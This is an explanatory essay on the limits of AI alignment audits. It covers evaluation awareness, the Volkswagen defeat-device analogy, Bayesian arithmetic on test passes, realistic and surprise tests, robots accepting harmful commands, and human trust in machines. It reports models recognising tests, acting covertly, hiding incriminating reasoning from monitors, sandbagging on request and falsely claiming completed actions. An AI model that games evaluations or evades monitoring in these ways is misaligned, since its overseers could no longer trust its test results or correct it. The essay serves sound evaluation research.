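The missing rate greatly affects how much confidence a passed audit justifies. Suppose, using invented figures, that a system has a 10% chance of having a hidden goal and that an audit raises a false alarm on 20% of harmless systems. If the audit detects 58% of systems with hidden goals, a pass lowers the chance from 10% to 5.5%. If it detects 22%, a pass lowers the chance only to 9.8%, because the audit is about as likely to flag a harmless system as it is to flag one with a hidden goal.

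In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a deception detector on a model's internal activations. It caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses in their tests and raised a false alarm on 1% of responses in ordinary conversation. Those are good figures, but they are for single responses rather than the model's goals. With a 1% false-alarm rate, a model that gave 10,000 honest answers a day would trigger about 100 false alarms daily. The team did not yet consider the detector a robust defence.

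### The assessment of Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and reported in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that the model achieved its best scores to date on the automated behavioural audit and was much less likely than recent models to take hard-to-reverse actions or exceed the limits set for it. The audit included roughly 2,000 scenarios, according to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (2026). Anthropic had also added longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations based on real incidents, and acknowledged that its testing "still has limits".

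Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, which describes the model's pre-release tests, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, or unintended aims, as "low". In July, Anthropic had rated the risk from a comparable model "very low". Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published three weeks before the release of Opus 5.5, attributes the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. So Anthropic's overall confidence fell even though the audit scores improved. This is reasonable, because a real incident can show that the audits missed something.

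Anthropic gives its reasons in its *Risk Report* (August 2026), which resembles a safety case. One of the report's main claims is that a severe hidden misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is "very unlikely". Anthropic bases this on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how it trained the models in question, and the alignment assessment. If such a misalignment did exist, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe, so the argument depends heavily on the misalignment being absent. Among the limitations, the report lists the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

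Outside evaluators tested less of Opus 5.5's alignment than Anthropic's announcement might suggest. Anthropic names Frontier Design and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, among the external evaluators who tested the model before release. METR (2026) had access for ten business days and tested how far the model could speed up AI research, but states that it did not try to assess the model's alignment. METR was not paid for the work, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it.

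METR also reviewed the misalignment section of the August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes this review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but METR says Anthropic removed nothing and the conclusions did not change. Such a review can find gaps in an argument but not a hidden goal in a model. The teams in Marks's experiment needed access to the model's internals and training data to find one. The case that Opus 5.5 has no harmful aims therefore rests largely on Anthropic's own tests.

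### Robots and harmful commands

A robot that runs on a language model can take orders in ordinary speech, including from people who want to hurt someone. Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models would approve such orders. Their study, *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, later appeared in the *International Journal of Social Robotics*.

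The researchers tested four chatbots available in December 2023. They told each chatbot that a language model was controlling a robot with arms and cameras, and asked it to rate a list of tasks. The list included 31 harmful tasks, such as theft, blackmail and taking away someone's mobility aid, and ordinary ones such as making coffee. In one version of the prompt, the chatbot rated how feasible each task was. In the other, it also rated whether the task was acceptable. The researchers considered four of the harmful tasks impossible to do properly, including sorting criminals from non-criminals by their appearance.

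| Failures | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Copilot (GPT-4) | Gemini | HuggingChat (Llama 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful tasks rated acceptable | 8 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Harmful tasks rated feasible | 17 | 4 | 7 | 13 |
| Impossible tasks rated feasible, in both versions together | 6 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The researchers called a model unsafe if it failed even one test, and all four models failed because they accepted the task of removing a person's mobility aid without permission. Wording made a large difference. ChatGPT and HuggingChat rejected "sexual predation" but accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes. A person giving a criminal order would be more likely to describe the action than to name the crime.

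The study shows that these four models were unfit to control a robot that takes orders from anyone. It is weak evidence of how often current models fail, because developers have replaced all four and the researchers ran each version of the prompt only once per model. The models also rated written descriptions of tasks rather than controlling a real robot. Azeem and colleagues count "feasible" as a form of approval, which is debatable because someone can recognise that a burglary is feasible without agreeing to commit it, so the first row of the table is the stronger evidence.

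Their pass mark of zero failures is strict, but they compare it to grounding a new aircraft when a critical part fails in an early test. They add that even a perfect score would not show that a robot was safe. By the statistical rule of three, if the 31 tasks were a random sample of harmful orders, a model that rejected all of them could still accept nearly one in ten.

A robot can refuse harmful orders and still have harmful aims of its own. It may refuse to help any burglar, yet sneak into private offices without being told to. A robot that obeys everyone may have no aim except to carry out its orders, which would make it about as dangerous as the person giving them. Azeem and colleagues cite the safety researcher Heidy Khlaaf, who argues that a system can meet its intended goals without being safe.

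Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had the company's best scores on the behavioural audit, but it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models in Anthropic's tests of software agents. Anthropic ran those tests without the extra safeguards it applies in normal use, so customers should encounter a more restrictive system. Someone who saw only the audit scores might still expect the model to be unusually hard to misuse.

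The guard in the lobby would need to test whether the robot refuses harmful orders and whether it has a harmful aim. For the first, a tester could tell it to photograph the shower room. For the second, the tester could leave the shower room door open, order lunch delivered to the sixth floor, and see where the robot goes.

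## What does a passed test prove if the system can recognise the test?

A tester who leaves the shower room door open learns something only if the robot behaves as it would on an ordinary delivery. American regulators once relied on a test that did not meet this condition.

### Volkswagen's emissions tests

From 2008 Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that passed the official emissions test but polluted heavily on the road. In that test a car runs on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed pattern of speeds, and nobody steers it. According to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) notice of violation, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the cars' software checked the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. When the readings matched the test procedure, the software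 turned the emissions controls fully on. In normal driving it turned them down, and the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the permitted level, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

The official test did not expose this. A team from West Virginia University and a non-profit research group, the International Council on Clean Transportation, measured exhaust from cars on the road and found far more pollution than the laboratory results predicted. According to the California Air Resources Board (CARB) document *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, the EPA and CARB then demanded an explanation, and Volkswagen admitted what it had done in September 2015. The case eventually covered about 590,000 vehicles. In 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

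The test results were accurate, since the cars did meet the standard in the laboratory, but they did not predict how the cars would perform on the road, and repeating the test would not have helped. Because the maker's engineers deliberately wrote the software to cheat, investigators could question them and read the code. When an AI system has learned to tell tests from real use, there may be no one who designed that behaviour and no code written to produce it.

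### How training can produce test recognition

Evaluation awareness is an AI system's recognition that someone is testing it. It can arise during training without a developer programming it. A language model's training data includes descriptions of AI tests, and reinforcement learning rewards whatever raises the score, which can include working out how the score is calculated.

In a September 2025 paper, "Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training", Apollo Research and OpenAI examined whether training could stop models from acting covertly, for example by claiming to have finished an impossible programming task. They gave models opportunities to act covertly, counted how often the models did so, and checked the models' written reasoning for remarks about being in a test.

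OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) describes an experimental run that was part of training the o3 model, before any safety training. Over the course of the run, the share of alignment tests in which the model remarked that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. The training itself aimed only to improve the model's capabilities and contained no alignment tests, so the model had not practised on them. The figure stayed at zero on capability tests, so the model had not simply started to call everything an alignment test.

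The paper also has evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn describes the experiment in his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. Covert behaviour became more common when the researchers removed recognition of the test from a model's reasoning, and less common when they inserted it into reasoning that had none. The effect was clear but partial. Hobbhahn suggests this is because the models weigh several considerations at once, or because deleting the visible remarks leaves some recognition behind.

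In the paper, training against covert behaviour reduced it, but some of that training also at least doubled the models' evaluation awareness. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues conclude in *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) that part of the improvement came from the models recognising the tests, and that the results alone therefore cannot establish that the models would behave better in real use.

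Recognising a test does not always make a model look better. In OpenAI's training run, the rate of bad actions ended about where it started, even though the model was reasoning much more about how it would be judged. A model can recognise a test but misjudge what the testers want. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) also raises the possibility that a model behaves worse because it has concluded that nothing in a simulation matters. So a failed test can mislead too, although an auditor would usually rather investigate a false alarm than miss a real problem.

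### How well current models recognise tests

The simplest way to measure whether a model can recognise a test is to ask it. Li and colleagues showed 12 models a mixture of 413 records from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The newest model did best within each of the three commercial families.

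This is close to an upper limit on what the models notice unprompted, since a model that cannot spot a test when asked to look for one probably won't spot it otherwise. But this assumes that the models answer honestly, which Li and colleagues point out nobody has tested.

Counting models' unprompted remarks about being tested gives a lower limit on how often they recognise tests, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 made such remarks in about 9% of the records from one alignment test. They also cite Anthropic's work on translating models' internal activations into words, which showed signs of test recognition in 26% of the problems in a programming benchmark and 16% of the cases in a test of destructive actions, but in under 1% of real conversations. In June 2026 Anthropic described evaluation awareness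 in its Mythos 5 model as "significant, and not always verbalized".

Internal signs that a model recognises a test do not show that it acts on that recognition. No single number measures how aware a model is of being tested, either. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six kinds of measurement on open models and found that the results were barely correlated. A model that often talks about tests may be no better than others at recognising them.

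When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it said the model's written reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI stressed that the finding came largely from tests with such instructions, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. Still, if auditors find few remarks about tests in Astra's reasoning, this is weaker evidence that it didn't recognise the tests than it would have been for Sol.

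### What twenty passes are worth

The effect on a clean record can be worked out with Bayes' rule. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system has bad aims. A system with good aims passes every test. One with bad aims passes every test it recognises, and half of those it does not. If it recognises a share r of the tests, its chance of passing any one of them is

q = r + (1 − r) ÷ 2

and after n passes in a row the probability that it has bad aims is

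P(bad | n passes) = 0.1 × qⁿ ÷ (0.1 × qⁿ + 0.9)

For 20 passes, this gives:

| Share of tests recognised | Chance of passing one test with bad aims | Probability of bad aims after 20 passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | About 1 in 10 million |
| 50% | 75% | About 1 in 2,800 |
| 90% | 95% | 3.8% |
| 99% | 99.5% | 9.1% |
| All | 100% | 10% |

If the system never recognises a test, 20 passes are enough evidence for most purposes. If it always does, the passes provide no evidence, as with Volkswagen's laboratory results. If it recognises 90% of tests, passes still provide some evidence, and about 270 of them could reduce the probability that the system has bad intentions to 1 in 10 million.

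That last figure depends heavily on the assumption that the tests are independent, meaning that recognising one makes the system no more likely to recognise the next. This is often unrealistic, because tests from the same tool tend to share the same giveaways. Suppose instead that there is a 90% chance that the system knows the giveaway and recognises every test, and a 10% chance that it recognises none. After 20 passes, the probability of bad aims is then 9.1% instead of 3.8%. Further passes of the same kind will never lower it, so the tester would need a different kind of test.

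The calculation also assumes that the system can tell tests from real use, rather than merely suspecting tests everywhere. A robot that took every delivery for a possible test would behave as well on the sixth floor as it did under examination. What does the damage is a difference between the two settings, which Vishwarupe and colleagues call the Evaluation Differential:

ED = rate of a behaviour in tests − rate in ordinary use

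One paper gives the example of a model that schemes in 5% of tests, where the acceptable limit is 10%, so it seems to pass. If testing suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the model schemes 25% of the time in ordinary use. The paper also proves that an average score across tests and ordinary use cannot reveal a difference between the two. A model that always misbehaves in one condition and never in the other has the same average as a model that misbehaves half the time in both. To find the gap, an auditor has to run the same tasks under both conditions, which requires at least one setting that the system takes for real use.

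### More realistic tests

The UK AI Security Institute has come close to building a test of ordinary work that models can't tell from real use. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built a simulated workplace that closely copied a real programming assistant, with the same tools and a similar way of handling requests. The simulation used everyday tasks taken from the institute's own use of the assistant. When models were shown a simulated record and a real one and asked which was simulated, the most accurate, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

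The models were much better at recognising a test when the tasks offered a chance to sabotage safety research, which is the behaviour the institute wanted to test. Making the setting more realistic cannot fully solve this, because if nobody gives a model such a task in real use, the task itself is a clue. Souly and colleagues add that if people do start giving models such tasks, the models should be about as suspicious in real use as in the test, and the test would again be a fair guide.

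Auditors can also get help from the model they are testing. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had an AI investigator draft several versions of each step in a simulated scenario. A copy of the tested model criticised the drafts and chose the most realistic one. The researchers then showed the model pairs of records, one from a test and one from real use, and counted how often it judged the test more realistic. A model that could not tell them apart would do so 50% of the time.

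| Model | Ordinary audit | Audit with the model's criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

Despite the gains, Opus 4.8 still identified the test 93 times in 100. The method also depends on honest criticism. A model with something to hide could withhold the most useful clues, leaving the auditors with tests that seemed realistic but that the model could still recognise.

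More realistic tests also drifted from what the auditors had meant to test, because the situations that best reveal bad aims are often contrived. But they revealed different faults. During long tasks, Opus 4.8 more often claimed to have taken actions it had not taken, which shorter and cruder tests had given it little chance to do. GPT-5.5 behaved better in the realistic tests, because much of its bad behaviour had been a drastic reaction to extreme situations.

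### Unannounced checks and real use

A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would add screening for defeat devices to its checks on manufacturers. A carmaker that does not know how or when the agency will test cannot program a car to look for one fixed procedure. The office could do something similar by having an employee order lunch like any other customer while a colleague watches the robot on the building's cameras. The delivery would be an ordinary one until the robot reached the open door.

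Surprise tests become easier to recognise when they are repeated. If the building always uses the same employee or the same door for them, and the maker trains its next model on records of past deliveries, that model may learn the pattern. Some dangers can also only be tested with fakes, which the robot may recognise. For example, nobody would leave real confidential papers on a desk to see whether a robot photographs them.

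Developers can also build tests from real conversations. Li and colleagues describe a method that Williams and colleagues at OpenAI proposed in 2025, in which a tester deletes the AI's last reply from a real conversation and has a new model write a replacement. Almost all of the new model's input is then genuine. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* argues that simulating real use gives better estimates than traditional testing of how often a model will misbehave after release, but says that traditional tests are still crucial for rare, severe misbehaviour.

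Sampling can miss rare behaviour, which is a serious limit when testing for intent. By the rule of three, 10,000 clean samples leave room for a failure rate of up to 3 in 10,000, and opportunities for harm might be rarer than that. Testers can create rare opportunities on purpose, but then they are inventing scenarios again. Samples taken after release avoid the problem of realism, but testers discover the harm only after it has happened. These samples also leave out customers who do not let the developer keep records.

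### Looking inside the system

If a system's behaviour in tests is suspect, auditors can try to suppress its recognition of the test. Anthropic tried this with Claude Opus 4.6 by suppressing the internal patterns associated with evaluation awareness. According to passages quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, this modestly increased some kinds of bad behaviour, particularly helping with misuse, and had little effect on other tests. Anthropic offered two possible explanations. The model might be easier to misuse in real life than the tests suggested. Or checking whether a request is a test might be part of how it detects suspicious requests, in which case it would do the same in real life and the ordinary test results would still be valid.

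The second reading is plausible for misuse, since a strange request is suspicious no matter who sends it. It would not explain why a model became more deceptive on its own initiative when it stopped suspecting a test.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found an internal distinction between test prompts and ordinary ones in all six models it studied. It is harder to confirm that a detector catches recognition the model never mentions, because there is usually no independent record of whether the model recognised the test. For *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers therefore trained a model to put a special symbol in its answer when it recognised a test, but not to mention this in its reasoning. Others can use the symbol to measure how well their detectors work. As with planted objectives, a detector that works on a model trained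 for this purpose may not work on one that learned its habits by accident.

Training a system not to recognise tests is risky because it might make the recognition less visible without reducing it. In one of OpenAI's tests, reasoning about oversight and rewards fell from 54.9% of cases to 2.7% between the end of the experimental run and the finished o3 model, and bad actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or to stop writing its reasons down. Hobbhahn has the same worry about every proposed remedy for evaluation awareness.

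### Do the remedies restore the value of testing?

Optimists can point out that tests do not need to be perfectly disguised. In the example above, even a system that recognises 90% of tests will eventually be caught if its recognition varies from one test to the next. Volkswagen's software reliably recognised one procedure but failed once somebody measured the cars another way. Ahlqvist and colleagues also observe that current models rarely appear to game their evaluations. In their experiments, using extra computing power for longer audits uncovered more bad behaviour than using it to make the tests more realistic. Anthropic likewise found that evaluation awareness had only modest effects on Opus 4.8's behaviour, though it called the trend worth watching.

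Sceptics reply that these observations come from the same tests whose reliability is in doubt, and that a model good at gaming its evaluations would appear not to be gaming them. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that if models often notice audits and can conceal bad aims when they notice, auditors should not expect to catch even a model whose aims are consistently bad. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimated that model's awareness of being evaluated.

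The optimists have the better case on everyday conduct, such as whether a model reports its work truthfully or a robot keeps to permitted corridors. Testers can copy these situations closely, repeat them in many forms and compare the results with real use. The sceptics are more convincing about rare, high-stakes acts, because the situation itself reveals the test, the tests are few and alike, and samples from real use contain almost no examples. Such tests are closer to the version of the calculation in which the probability stays at 9.1% however many the system passes.

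Redwood suggests judging how much a clean audit is worth by separately measuring how well a model can conceal things when asked to. If a model fails at this even when it tries, its clean record deserves more weight. A clean audit of Astra would be less reassuring, because testers who told it to underperform on evaluations without being caught found that it could. OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading a model's reasoning.

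## How do people decide whether to trust a machine, and how well do they judge?

A guard at a front desk has to judge a delivery robot by its appearance, its earlier visits, the scanner's results, and perhaps a certificate on its lid, because the guard will probably never read an audit of its software. Psychologists have studied for decades how people judge machines on this kind of evidence, and how often they get it wrong.

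### Too much trust and too little

Trust is miscalibrated when it is higher or lower than a system's capabilities justify. Lee and See call the first overtrust and the second distrust, though many researchers now call the second undertrust. Overtrust can lead to misuse, in which people rely on a machine in ways that violate its design assumptions, such as sending a robot built for dry lobbies across an icy car park. Undertrust can lead to disuse, in which people reject a machine that would have helped them.

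*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Human-Robot Trust* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) gives a possible example of disuse. In 2007 the US military deployed an armed robot called SWORD in Iraq. It was fully operational, but soldiers never used it in the field because they did not trust it to work properly in dangerous situations. This was undertrust only if the robot was dependable, and the soldiers may have been right not to use it.

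Lee and See add that trust should be specific, so a guard who has watched a robot use the lift for a month should not trust its payload any more as a result.

Calibration also needs feedback, and security work provides very little. If a robot falls over at one kerb in ten, the guard will notice within days. But if one robot in a million carries a bomb, a guard who searches every robot and a guard who searches none will both almost certainly retire without seeing an explosion, and both will take that as proof that their approach was right.

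### How researchers measure trust

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people to rate statements such as "I can depend on it" on a scale from 1 to 5. Hancock and colleagues found that studies of robots relied almost entirely on such ratings, usually taken once after a single interaction. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in Human–Robot Interaction (HRI)* (2025), a systematic review, found that 29% of the studies it examined did not define trust and only 21% used an established tool to measure it.

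Researchers can also watch what people do, for example whether they open a door for a robot or take a computer's advice. Strictly speaking this measures reliance, and it says something about calibration only if the researchers know when the machine was right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with AI advice about German listings, sorts people's decisions like this:

| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
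|---|---|---|
| The person follows it | Correct adherence | Detrimental adherence |
| The person overrides it | Detrimental override | Corrective override |

Suppose the advice is right in a share a of cases. A person follows it in a share R of the cases where it is right and a share W of the cases where it is wrong. For a yes-or-no decision, the person will then be right in a share

a × R + (1 − a) × (1 − W)

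of all cases. For instance, scanner software might be right about 80% of robots. A guard who follows it 95% of the time, whether or not it is right, will make the correct decision in 77% of cases. A colleague who follows 90% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice will be correct in 84%. The first guard relies on the software more and would probably give it a higher rating, but makes worse decisions. A measure that pushed both guards' ratings up would look like a success on a questionnaire.

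Trust ratings predict behaviour to some extent. In Booth and colleagues' dormitory experiment, people who reported more trust in autonomous systems were more likely to help the robot (a correlation of 0.38, where 1 would be a perfect match). In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked people how much of an imaginary €100,000 inheritance they would let a financial adviser invest. Among those with a software adviser, trust ratings explained 24% of the variation in the amount. In both experiments people rated their trust after they had acted, so some may have adjusted their ratings to fit what they had done.

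### What makes people trust a robot

Hancock and colleagues combined the results of earlier studies in a meta-analysis. They started with 168 articles, but only 10 had usable correlations and 11 experiments qualified. For the experiments, they calculated d, the difference between two groups' average trust divided by the spread of trust within the groups. A d of 0.71 means the average person in the more trusting group trusts the robot more than about 76% of the other group do.

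| What varied | Correlation with trust | Effect in experiments (d) |
|---|---|---|
| All factors together | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| The robot's performance, such as its reliability | 0.34 | 0.71 (two studies) |
| The robot's attributes, such as its appearance and personality | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| The surroundings, such as the task and the team | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| The person | 0.09 | −0.02 (two studies) |

Performance ranks highest on both measures, but its experimental figure comes from two studies. The near-zero results for the person reflect how few studies had examined people's experience, training or workload, and Hancock and colleagues warn against concluding that these do not matter.

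Members of the team repeated the meta-analysis in 2016 for automation of all kinds. Across 30 experimental studies, the overall effect was smaller, at 0.48, but the correlation was higher, at 0.34. A later meta-analysis of robot studies again found that experiments that varied the robot's performance were the most likely to show improved trust. There is tentative evidence that children have less trust in the competence of more human-like robots.

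People trust a robot more when it performs well, which is reassuring because a robot's record is good evidence of its ability. But that record is little help in judging its sender, maker or payload. A meta-analysis of what raises trust also cannot show whether the extra trust was deserved.

### The robot at the dormitory door

Booth and colleagues ran their dormitory experiment on several evenings in March 2016, with 108 people, mostly students, in 72 trials. In some trials the robot asked to be let in, with or without the cookies and delivery branding, and in others it asked to be let out. The table gives the number of trials in which people helped.

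| | People on their own | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Plain robot asking to go in | 3 of 16 (19%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| Food-delivery robot asking to go in | 16 of 21 (76%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Plain robot asking to go out | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1 of 1 |

The samples are small. Three out of 16 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 4% to 46%, and 16 out of 21 with anything from 53% to 92%. Since these ranges do not overlap, the disguise almost certainly worked on people who were alone, but the size of its effect is uncertain. Groups let the robot in at a high rate with or without the disguise. The difference between the rates at which students let the robot in and out could easily be due to chance, so there is no firm evidence that they treated entry as the greater risk.

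Many people who met the plain robot said they could not work out its intention. The disguised robot's box and logo gave people an innocent explanation. Almost everyone who met it said it was delivering cookies, and nobody mentioned an unclear purpose as a reason for helping or refusing. One group asked the plain robot whether it had a swipe card. It repeated its request without answering, and they let it in.

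In 15 trials, somebody said that the robot might be a bomb. People helped it through the door in 13 of these trials (seven of eight individuals and six of seven groups), compared with 29 of the other 57. The difference is not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.078). Some people mentioned the bomb only in the interview afterwards, so they may not have thought of it while the robot was in front of them. One passage in the paper also suggests that the interviewers asked only those who had helped about their "concerns or hesitations", which would have drawn more mentions of bombs from them. The result shows that people can name a danger minutes after failing to act on it, but not that suspicion makes them more helpful.

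Booth and colleagues suggest each person may have assumed someone else would deal with the problem, especially in a building with its own security staff. The office has the same weakness if the guard assumes the customer knows what is in the robot and the customer assumes the guard has checked.

The paper counts every successful entry as overtrust, which is too simple. One student let the robot in just to share the video on Snapchat. Others may have found it rude to refuse and might have held the door for a human stranger too. The experiment had no human comparison, but the paper cites a 1999 US government test in which undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts. Students may also become more careful after hearing of a real case, such as the bomb threat at Oregon State University.

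### The robot guide in the smoke

The people in the dormitory knew nothing about the robot's record, but some participants in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) had already seen their robot perform badly. At Georgia Tech, a robot guided each of 26 participants to a room, taking an obviously roundabout route with half of them. While the participant was in the room, the researchers released artificial smoke into the hallway and set off the fire alarm. The participants knew a straightforward way out, but all 26 followed the robot when it directed them elsewhere. Several later explained that they had trusted its lit sign, which read "EMERGENCY GUIDE ROBOT".

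In a small follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in. Robinette told The Christian Science Monitor that the team had expected some people, but not all, to trust the robot (*Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, 2016).

Only about 13 people had seen the robot make mistakes. All of them followed it, but by the reasoning behind the rule of three, that result is still consistent with about a fifth of people refusing. The participants also knew they were in a university study, and some may have assumed that the university would not let a robot lead them into a fire. According to Georgia Tech, people in the team's earlier computer simulations had not trusted a robot that had made mistakes. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a sign and a sense of urgency can lead people to follow a robot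 despite its bad record, but weak evidence of how often this would happen in a real fire.

Robinette and colleagues conclude that robots in dangerous situations must either work perfectly or clearly show when they are malfunctioning. No robot works perfectly, so it would need some signal, such as a warning light. The light would help with ordinary faults, but an intruder who had taken control of the robot would leave it off.

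Following a machine past a known exit is a case of automation bias, which *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes as deferring to a system even when contradictory evidence is available. People can also miss a danger because the machine has not pointed it out. A guard who sees a green light on the scanner may not inspect a loose wire under the robot's lid. This habit is understandable because nearly every green light the guard has seen was correct.

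### Mistake or malice?

People readily describe machines as having motives and deserving credit. Hancock and colleagues mention a bomb disposal unit that named its robot "Sgt. Talon", promoted it, and awarded it Purple Hearts, the medal for wounded American soldiers. The soldiers may have been joking, but experimental evidence indicates that people see intentions in machines' actions and that this affects how they interpret a failure.

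In 2010, Short and colleagues at Yale had people play rock, paper, scissors against a robot that sometimes cheated. When the robot lost a round and declared itself the winner, players tended to think it had malfunctioned. When it changed its gesture to a winning one after seeing theirs, they were more likely to think it had cheated on purpose.

In their 2021 book *How Humans Judge Machines*, Hidalgo and colleagues compared how Americans reacted to the same mishaps when a person was responsible and when a machine was. They concluded that people judge humans largely by their intentions and machines largely by the outcome. This fits the Yale result if people treat a machine as a device until it does something that looks deliberate. Politeness does not seem to excuse poor results either. In *Politeness cannot make up for robots' errors*, people trusted the robot most when it was both polite and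 correct.

A guard who sees a robot slip through a closing door will phone the maker if they think it has malfunctioned, or the police if they think it is intruding. The guard can be wrong either way, because a robot that has learned to use any open door may just look clumsy, and one with a faulty map may look as if it is sneaking in.

### Do certificates and warnings change trust?

If people judge by signs and logos, an honest certificate should help them. Tausch and colleagues tested this with 520 people recruited online in Germany. One group had a software adviser with no quality assurance. A second had one with a certificate from TÜV, a German body best known for inspecting cars, and a third had one with a mathematical proof that it worked correctly. A fourth group had a human adviser.

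| | No assurance | Certificate | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 |
| Average investment | €51,673 | €54,454 | €56,020 |
| Sense of understanding the adviser (1 to 5) | 2.95 | 3.16 | 3.30 |

Neither the certificate nor the proof raised trust. People gave larger sums to the adviser with a proof, as Tausch and colleagues point out, but differences this large would arise by chance more than half the time if the labels had no effect. The only clear effect was that people shown the proof felt they understood the adviser better, although they had been told little about how such proofs work.

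Participants were then randomly told that their adviser had gained 10% a year or lost 3% a year. Trust was far higher after a gain (d = 1.25), even though the text mentioned market conditions as a cause. Luck therefore affected trust much more than a proof did. Similarly, one smooth delivery may give a guard more confidence than months of testing, even though the delivery is much weaker evidence.

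This experiment does not settle whether certificates work. The money was imaginary, and each label came with a sentence about what it did not guarantee, which may have cancelled the label's effect. Participants may even have been right to leave their trust unchanged, since a proof that an adviser respects its client's wishes does not show that it will make a profit. Tausch and colleagues review earlier research on online shops, which found that seals sometimes raised trust and sometimes had no effect. In one case, a seal that covered a shop's business and security practices raised customers' expectations of its products. A guard could make the same mistake by treating a certificate for a robot's software as evidence about its payload.

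People also have to trust whoever issues the label. In interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), some people talked about trusting a label and its issuer, while others talked about trusting the AI system itself. Some also worried that technical measures would overwhelm or bore ordinary users.

A warning can lower people's trust in a machine without measurably reducing its influence on them. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner that only identified the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect. A banner warning that it might agree with users even when they were wrong lowered trust slightly (d between −0.11 and −0.18). But people who saw the warning were about as convinced that they were in the right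 as those who saw no banner, and no more willing to apologise or make amends. Measuring trust alone would therefore have suggested that the warning worked. The results leave room for a small benefit, however, and advice about a personal conflict is very different from security.

### Do explanations lead to better decisions?

An explanation gives people something to check, but it does not always help them judge a machine's answers. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people, described in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), longer explanations made people more confident in an AI system's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites research in which people took the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and did not evaluate its content.

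*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites evidence that people rely on AI more appropriately when an explanation shows where and why the system might fail. A guard checking a delivery robot, for example, would find "this scan does not show the area behind the battery" more useful than a page on how the scanner works.

Disclosed test results affect trust too. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reviews an experiment in which a model's stated accuracy, and the accuracy people saw for themselves, influenced trust more than the confidence score attached to each prediction. Other work it reviews found that showing confidence scores helped calibrate trust but did not by itself improve the decisions people and the model made together.

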